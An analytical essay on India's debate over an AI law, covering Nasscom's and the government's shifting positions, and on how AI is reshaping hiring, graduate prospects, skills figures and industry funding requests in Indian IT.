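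Nasscom has asked for more legal clarity on data consent. India's data protection law does not settle whether consent a company obtained for one purpose also allows it to train a model on the data. Nasscom and another trade association, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, both raised this in submissions, according to IMA India's *Rules of an Unruly Game*. IMA India adds that the country has no AI liability statute, so companies cannot estimate their legal exposure for a flawed credit assessment or a tool that contributes to a misdiagnosis. These gaps hurt both businesses and the public, and filling them one at a time could take years.

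### The arguments for a law

Pattanaik opens his case for an AI Act with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. A computer system used by the state of Telangana had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner with a similar name, and officials accepted the result. Hers was one of thousands of families that lost benefits and had to prove they were poor enough to receive them. No law required an official to explain the decision or review it.

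This case shows a weakness in relying on sectoral regulators, because the system belonged to a government. Pattanaik complains that almost all of India's existing measures target platforms and private companies, and he wants a law that holds the state to the same standard as business. Nasscom's November statement was about enabling innovation and managing risk, and offered no specific remedy for people in the widow's position.

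Pattanaik also objects that a single ministry issues the current rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000, without a vote in Parliament. The ministry can therefore impose and withdraw a rule quickly, as it did in March 2024. The industry remembers that episode as a warning against hasty regulation, but Pattanaik uses it to argue for legislation. He has a point, since a company planning a product for several years might prefer a law that one ministry cannot rewrite in two weeks.

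In The Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*, Pavan Duggal, a technology lawyer, called the Information Technology Act "thoroughly inadequate" for AI. He wants a dedicated law and a National AI Accountability Authority that could give effective remedies to people harmed by AI. Trade bodies "definitely want minimal regulation", he said, because they expect it to bring more innovation. But he warned against over-regulation and said that minimal, very clear rules would help innovation. He disagrees with Nasscom largely about whether existing law can provide those rules.

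Jain and Tiwari (2026) go much further in *India's AI Reckoning*. They want India to replace its light-touch approach with a comprehensive law that also protects workers. They would treat healthcare and finance as high-risk and require companies to get regulatory approval before deploying AI-led automation there. This would revive something like the permission rule of March 2024, though for two industries rather than the whole internet. Requiring approval could prevent serious mistakes, but regulators would need enough skilled staff to assess each system, and a hospital might have to wait months for a useful tool.

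The best argument against a broad law is that India mostly uses models built elsewhere. Mangalwedhe told Business Standard that a blanket law could burden start-ups and global capability centres that build on foreign models. He would keep rules for the models themselves voluntary until an Indian lab trains one at the largest scale, but would make rules binding where companies deploy AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services.

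This division is sensible, but it is somewhat uncomfortable for Nasscom because the binding duties would fall on many of its members. It also leaves a gap. An Indian bank that uses a foreign model, for example, may be unable to find a dangerous flaw in it, let alone fix it. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, therefore wants an independent regulator that can demand tests of high-risk and frontier systems (the most capable models), investigate incidents and delay a release. He would leave lower-risk uses to voluntary standards.

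Mohanty found similar divisions in an earlier review of self-regulation in India, including a dispute over whether to classify the risk of models, applications or both.

### The government changes its position

The government's preference for existing law lasted about eight months. In June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said a new legal framework might be necessary. On 3 July Krishnan said the government had dealt with various concerns under existing rules but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Six days later he said MeitY would consult different groups and begin drafting, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

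Krishnan gave part of the explanation later that month, when he said that the United States had been the loudest voice against AI regulation but was now regulating access to certain frontier models. He wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that did not stifle innovation (Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026)).

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. The paper would form the basis for regulation, but he said a law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal rules with technical solutions (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). He also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI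 regulations next month*, 2026). Even if India passes an AI law, it could therefore include much of what Nasscom wants.

Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, without explaining what had changed, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). By 6 December the consultation paper was about a month late, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

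### Velamakanni's call for binding rules

A few days before Vaishnaw promised the paper, Velamakanni spoke in response to events in Washington. On 29 September, President Trump and senior executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models through internal controls, set up oversight teams, submit to independent audits and give their boards a role in oversight. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalties, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* (2026).

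The news agency PTI asked Indian industry figures whether India should do something similar. Velamakanni did not want to copy the accord, which he saw as largely a push for self-policing. Voluntary approaches were "necessary but woefully insufficient", he said in Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He said India needed binding rules, including on transparency, and pointed to pharmaceuticals and aviation, where strong and technically competent regulators had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation.

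He also wanted India to work with other countries on preventing the worst outcomes, without its citizens losing access to frontier models. That access matters to the industry, which relies heavily on foreign models. Ganesh Gopalan, chief executive of the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, told PTI that global models should face the same rules as Indian ones because they compete for the same customers.

Velamakanni's remarks do not amount to a demand for a separate AI law, since the government could put binding duties into existing statutes or leave them to sectoral regulators. His position and Nasscom's November statement could therefore be compatible on that point, but they are much harder to reconcile on timing. Velamakanni said safety must "stay ahead of capability to prevent catastrophic risks", whereas Nasscom had advised against regulating harms that were still hypothetical. His examples support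 regulating before harm occurs, since a drug regulator asks for evidence before patients take a new medicine and an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers.

It is not clear that he was speaking for Nasscom, as PTI identified him both as its chairman and as chief executive of Fractal. A chairman's remarks are influential, but Nasscom's members have not necessarily agreed to them as policy. Nambiar does not appear to have responded to the remarks publicly.

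## AI skills, jobs and India's place in the AI industry

Nambiar has talked about jobs and skills much more than about regulation, and he has become more pessimistic, at least about young people's prospects. In February 2026 he said AI was redefining jobs, not replacing them. By November he was warning that new graduates could struggle to find work in the technology industry. Both statements can be true, because an industry can keep growing while hiring fewer beginners.

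Before he became Nasscom's president, Nambiar called generative AI "overhyped" in the short term and "underestimated" in the long term, according to DT Next. He expected it to affect people whose work is mostly mental, such as equity analysts and statisticians, more than technicians who repair air conditioners. He also called it a great equaliser, because it helps less capable workers most. Those workers could still lose their jobs, because if a tool makes an average programmer nearly as good as an excellent one, a company may need fewer programmers of either kind.

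### The 2025 talent forecast

In *The Inflection Point for Indian Tech*, a 2025 interview in MIT Sloan Management Review India, Nambiar said India's AI talent pool would grow from 600,000–650,000 people in 2022 to more than 1.25 million in 2027. He expected the AI market to grow by 25–35% a year and said this could lead to a talent shortage.

The talent pool would roughly double in five years, growing by about 15% a year. A market that grows by 25% a year triples over the same period, and at 35% it becomes about 4.5 times as large. The difference between these growth rates doesn't measure a shortage of workers, because revenue also depends on how much each worker brings in. If the workforce grows by 15% a year and revenue per worker by 9%, revenue grows by 25% without any shortage. For revenue to grow by 35%, revenue per worker would have to rise by about 17% a year. That is fast, but AI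 tools can make engineers more productive, and a company can sell the same software to more customers without hiring many more people.

The forecast's figures, and much of the wording around them, match Deloitte and Nasscom's *Advancing India's AI Skills*, which gives them as growth in *demand* for AI talent. In the interview, the same figures describe a "talent pool", which sounds like supply. If 1.25 million is the number of people employers will want, the forecast does not indicate how many will be available.

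Some more direct evidence of a shortage comes from Quess, a staffing company, which estimated in 2025 that India's workforce could fill only one in ten vacant positions for generative AI engineers, according to Shaastra's *AI engine*. Quess has a commercial interest in jobs being hard to fill.

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), written with help from Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, concluded that India's technology workforce as a whole could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or gain up to 4 million, depending on what the country does now. The report is more useful as a call to action than as a forecast because that range is so wide.

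### Who counts as AI-skilled

Nasscom's totals for AI training have grown quickly, but its figures for advanced training are inconsistent:

| When | Any AI training | Advanced AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 1 million | 73,000 (leading listed companies only) |
| February 2026 | Over 2 million | 200,000–300,000 |
| June 2026 | Over 2 million | 100,000–200,000 |

Nambiar gave the 2025 figures in his interview. The February figures come from Nasscom's annual review, and the June figures from a Nasscom statement in Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution* (2026). The June figure for advanced skills is lower, but the number of people with those skills is unlikely to have fallen in four months. The difference may be due to scope, since the June statement was about technology services companies and the review covered the whole industry. However,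 the total was 2 million both times, so the advanced figures are probably rough.

Nasscom did not define "AI-skilled" in either statement, so the term could cover both a clerk who has taken a short course and an engineer who trains models. In their skills paper, Deloitte and Nasscom divide the workforce into five groups: people with general AI literacy, people who use AI in their own jobs, IT staff who integrate it into existing systems, developers who build AI software, and experts who can create models from scratch.

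The totals seem to depend heavily on employers' own training programmes. According to Deloitte and Nasscom, TCS trained 350,000 employees in AI in 2023–24 and Wipro trained 220,000. However, completing a course is weak evidence that someone can do a job. The total of 2 million is about a third of the industry's workforce, and only 5–10% of those people had advanced training, according to the June figures.

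### Jobs in early 2026

In early 2026, after new AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork alarmed investors in Indian IT companies, Nambiar said fears that such tools would eliminate technology services were "strongly wrong", according to Raj in *‘Concerns wrong’*. Nambiar argued that large companies have complicated systems and regulatory duties, and would need IT firms to make AI work within them. In February he told Investment Reports that AI was "not replacing jobs, but redefining them", and that nearly every role would eventually use it.

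Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL, disagreed. On the opening day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that month, he said that IT companies were driven by profit and that anyone who believed they would create employment "must be dreaming", according to IANS's *Indian IT firms to remain focused on profits rather than jobs* (2026). He expected start-ups to create new jobs on a mass scale.

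Nasscom released its annual review about a week later. Nambiar told Kelkar (2026), in *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom*, that the industry had added about 135,000 people in the year to March 2026, up from 133,000 the year before. This supports his claim that the industry as a whole was still creating jobs. But much of the growth came from foreign companies' global capability centres, and Nasscom officials said hiring from university campuses had fallen significantly.

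*AI Dampens Tech Hiring In India, 2.3% Growth in FY26 vs FY25* (Jacob, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 6.1% and the workforce by only 2.3%, to 5.95 million. Revenue per worker therefore rose by almost 4%. AI may be one reason, though a shift towards better-paid work or a change in exchange rates could have the same effect.

At the press conference for the review, reporters asked Nambiar about press reports that women in rural India suffered mental trauma from work that helps make AI systems safe for users. He acknowledged "issues around conditions of the labour", but said the larger story was that AI was creating employment "at an unprecedented scale" for people who otherwise could not have had it, according to LexisNexis' *AI’s positives outweigh human and climate impact* (2026).

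This is a poor answer to a complaint about working conditions. A job can be a woman's best option and still harm her, and her employer could offer counselling or limit her exposure without eliminating the job. The number of new jobs matters to whether the work should exist, but the reports were not about that. Nambiar did add that Nasscom was taking responsible AI into account.

In an April interview, *AI is now the 'foundational operating system': Nasscom President Rajesh Nambiar* (Padmanabhan, 2026), Nambiar again rejected the idea of net job losses. He wanted people to look at the whole industry rather than any one segment. He listed new roles, including AI governance leads, designers of human-machine interfaces, and safety testers for healthcare and finance, but did not say how many such jobs there were. Most of these roles sound like work for people who already know an industry well,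 which few new graduates do.

### Fewer places for graduates

Employment looks much weaker at the largest IT firms than in the industry as a whole. TCS's workforce fell by almost 4% in the year to March 2026, from 607,979 to 584,519, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026). It shrank even though the company hired 44,000 new graduates that year. TCS planned to hire only about 25,000 the following year, a fall of 43%, according to The Mainstream's *AI to boost India’s tech growth and hiring outlook despite short-term slowdown*. In October CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) described the same trend across the country's biggest IT firms.

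AI is not the only cause. In *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*, Sangeetha G (2026) reports that the ratings agency Crisil blamed weak global demand as well as a change in how the industry works. But Aditya Jhaver, a director at Crisil, did not expect mass recruitment to return even if revenue growth went back above 10%, because clients were asking for the same results from fewer people. If he is right, a recovery in the American economy would help the companies much more than it would help graduates.

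Srikanth Velamakanni, Nasscom's new chairman, acknowledged the slowdown in April but said AI was "not going to be a threat" to the industry. In October, Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani called fears of job losses in IT services "hogwash" and "disaster marketing", and said AI would increase demand for IT firms because adopting it requires complex changes to a business, according to Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026). He may be right about demand, but a firm can win more work and still hire fewer graduates.

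The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, considered this problem in an October 2026 white paper, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*. Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) summarises the paper's argument. The centre looks at individual tasks rather than whole occupations, because AI can take over some of a worker's tasks without eliminating the job. This part of the argument agrees with Nambiar's claim that AI redefines jobs.

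The centre then points out that junior roles have worked as "an apprenticeship". A new software tester, for example, runs hundreds of routine checks. Each check is worth little, but over a few years the tester learns how programs fail and which failures matter. If AI runs the checks, the company still needs a senior person to judge the results, but it has lost its usual way of training one, even though the junior job still exists.

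No single company has a strong reason to fix this. Training beginners is expensive and they may leave for a competitor, so each firm would prefer to hire people someone else has trained. If every firm does this, experienced staff will eventually run short, as industry experts told CNA could happen. The IIT Madras centre wants employers to plan training and routes into new roles for their workers. It also calls for more research on the Indian labour market, which is sensible because its paper describes a risk but does not measure how many careers AI has already disrupted.

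Nambiar's main remedy has been education. In February he said graduates often needed months of extra training before they could do useful work. Infosys trains its recruits for 19 to 23 weeks, and a 2025 study by the testing company Mercer-Mettl found that only 42.6% of graduates were ready for a job, according to The Decoder's *India's 1.5 million annual IT graduates face an industry that's moving on*. In July Nambiar said Nasscom was working with the University Grants Commission, which oversees India's universities, to put AI into curricula "across levels" (IANS's *NASSCOM bats for AI-driven transformation of education system* (2026)). The government had already set up its own task force, which studied existing computer science degrees, according to News On AIR's *Govt collaborates with industry for overhaul of AI curriculum* (2026).

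V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's Chief Economic Adviser, said of management education that "adding one AI elective will not be enough" (IANS, *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work*, 2026). He expected AI to remove the entry-level work through which young people learn, and he wanted colleges to concentrate on developing students' judgment.

### The warning of November 2026

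Nambiar's tone changed in an interview that Nikkei Asia published on 6 November, which the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in detail in *印度IT行业领袖警告：AI或致应届毕业生更难进入科技行业* (2026). He said that new graduates could find it harder to enter the industry as AI took over basic programming and software testing. He called this a real worry for them and said he did not want to gloss over it. He added that students' skills might already be out of date on the day they graduated.

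He also gave a reason unrelated to what universities teach, which is that IT firms are moving from charging clients for the number of people on a project to charging for results. A beginner brings in money from the first day if the client pays for each person. But when the client pays the same however many people do the work, a beginner who is still learning is mostly a cost.

This makes his emphasis on curricula less convincing. A better degree would help an individual student compete and would save companies some training. But if firms need fewer juniors for each contract, better degrees may affect who gets the jobs more than the number of jobs. India's engineering and technology institutions had nearly 2.6 million students enrolled, according to the same account, and researchers at Azim Premji University estimated that about 11 million Indian graduates were unemployed in 2023.

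Nambiar still expected a good outcome. He described the present as a "rebalancing" that would last until new AI work made up for the income firms were losing from maintaining clients' older systems. He thought the industry would survive, along with 80–85% of its companies.

Later that month Nasscom made a similar argument in a research report. According to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026), Nasscom said AI was affecting entry-level roles in software maintenance and reducing the need for call centre staff, and that revenue growth was "decoupling from increase in headcount". It expected a reset of 12 to 18 months with moderate growth. It also expected new customers, because cheaper software development would let small and medium-sized businesses buy systems they could not afford before. The article gives no Nasscom estimate of how many jobs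 these customers would create.

### India's place in the AI industry

Nambiar sees AI as a chance for India to become a producer of technology rather than mainly a consumer. In his interview with Investment Reports, he named three strengths: India's great diversity of language, culture and data; its digital public infrastructure (national systems such as Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments); and its technology workforce of almost 6 million. A company could combine all three in, say, a voice assistant that lets a farmer apply for a loan in Marathi and receive the money through UPI.

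In the month of the AI Impact Summit, PIB published a similar list of India's strengths, mainly its young population, digital infrastructure and start-ups. These help with building applications but matter less for building the largest models, which depends more on computing power and money. Foreign companies can also benefit from India's language diversity, since they too can train models on Hindi or Tamil.

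Nambiar nevertheless wants India to work at every level of AI, from computing infrastructure through foundation models to applications. BCG's *India Tech's Next Innings* is more cautious and advises India to set priorities because it "cannot lead across every frontier technology segment simultaneously". The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because Nambiar spoke of taking part at every level, not of leading. But public money is limited, and spending it on new language models leaves less for retraining workers.

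The main public programme is the IndiaAI Mission. Its plans included start-up funding and about 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Nambiar said in 2025 that the Mission had helped India build a "robust AI ecosystem", but that the country still needed affordable computing power, shared laboratories, more open data and investors willing to wait for returns. The Mission was supposed to supply several of these.

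To judge whether the Mission had succeeded, it would be more useful to know whether start-ups can get time on its chips when they need it, and whether anyone uses the resulting models, than to count the chips. India started from a weak position. Deloitte and Nasscom wrote that it lacked globally recognised technology product companies known for their AI. AI still brings in only a small share of the industry's revenue, and some of that comes from work that relies on foreign models.

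The Mission is also part of India's attempt to develop sovereign AI, which means models, data and computing power that the country controls. Nambiar said in July 2026 that AI had become a strategic tool that could influence geopolitical power, which is the usual argument for sovereign AI. A country that depends on foreign models can lose access to them if another government restricts exports or a company changes its terms.

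He also hopes that India will become a global computing hub. This is a different goal, because India could achieve it without gaining much control over AI. He pointed out that India generates a significant share of the world's data but hosts only a small part of it, and he expected Indian companies and large foreign cloud companies to build more data centres there. A foreign company's data centre near Mumbai would bring investment and keep data in the country, but the company would still own the computers and might have to obey its home government.

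Data centres also tend to employ few people once they are running, so they would provide few jobs for the graduates Nambiar is worried about. They use a lot of electricity too, though Nambiar has said that companies are expanding with a strong emphasis on sustainability. At the February press conference Velamakanni, then Nasscom's vice chairman, argued that improvements in the human condition outweighed the climate impact, but he does not appear to have offered figures for either.

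### The request for public money

On 24 November 2026 Nasscom published its requests for the 2027–28 national budget. The main one was an "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme", according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). MeitY and the finance ministry would jointly design the scheme, which would run for an initial three years. Under the scheme, the government would help technology companies develop and sell AI products and services and retrain their employees for new roles.

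IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reports that Nasscom also asked for a cybersecurity programme for small businesses and several tax changes. One of these changes would raise the pay limit for a tax deduction on new jobs from 25,000 to 100,000 rupees a month. That would make the deduction available for many more technology jobs, though companies would also claim it for people they would have hired anyway.

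The case for public help with retraining is reasonable, since companies that fear losing trained staff to competitors will probably train too few people. The case for helping profitable IT exporters develop products is weaker, because the companies would keep most of the gains. The government could deal with part of this by paying only for training that leads to a job, reserving some of the money for new graduates, and having someone other than the companies count the results.

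Nasscom therefore wants the government to spend more on the industry while imposing few new binding duties on it. These requests are compatible, and many industries make both. But public money usually comes with conditions, and the government could use the scheme to require some of the responsible AI practices that Nasscom has so far only recommended. For example, it could require companies that want the subsidy to publish the results of their bias tests.
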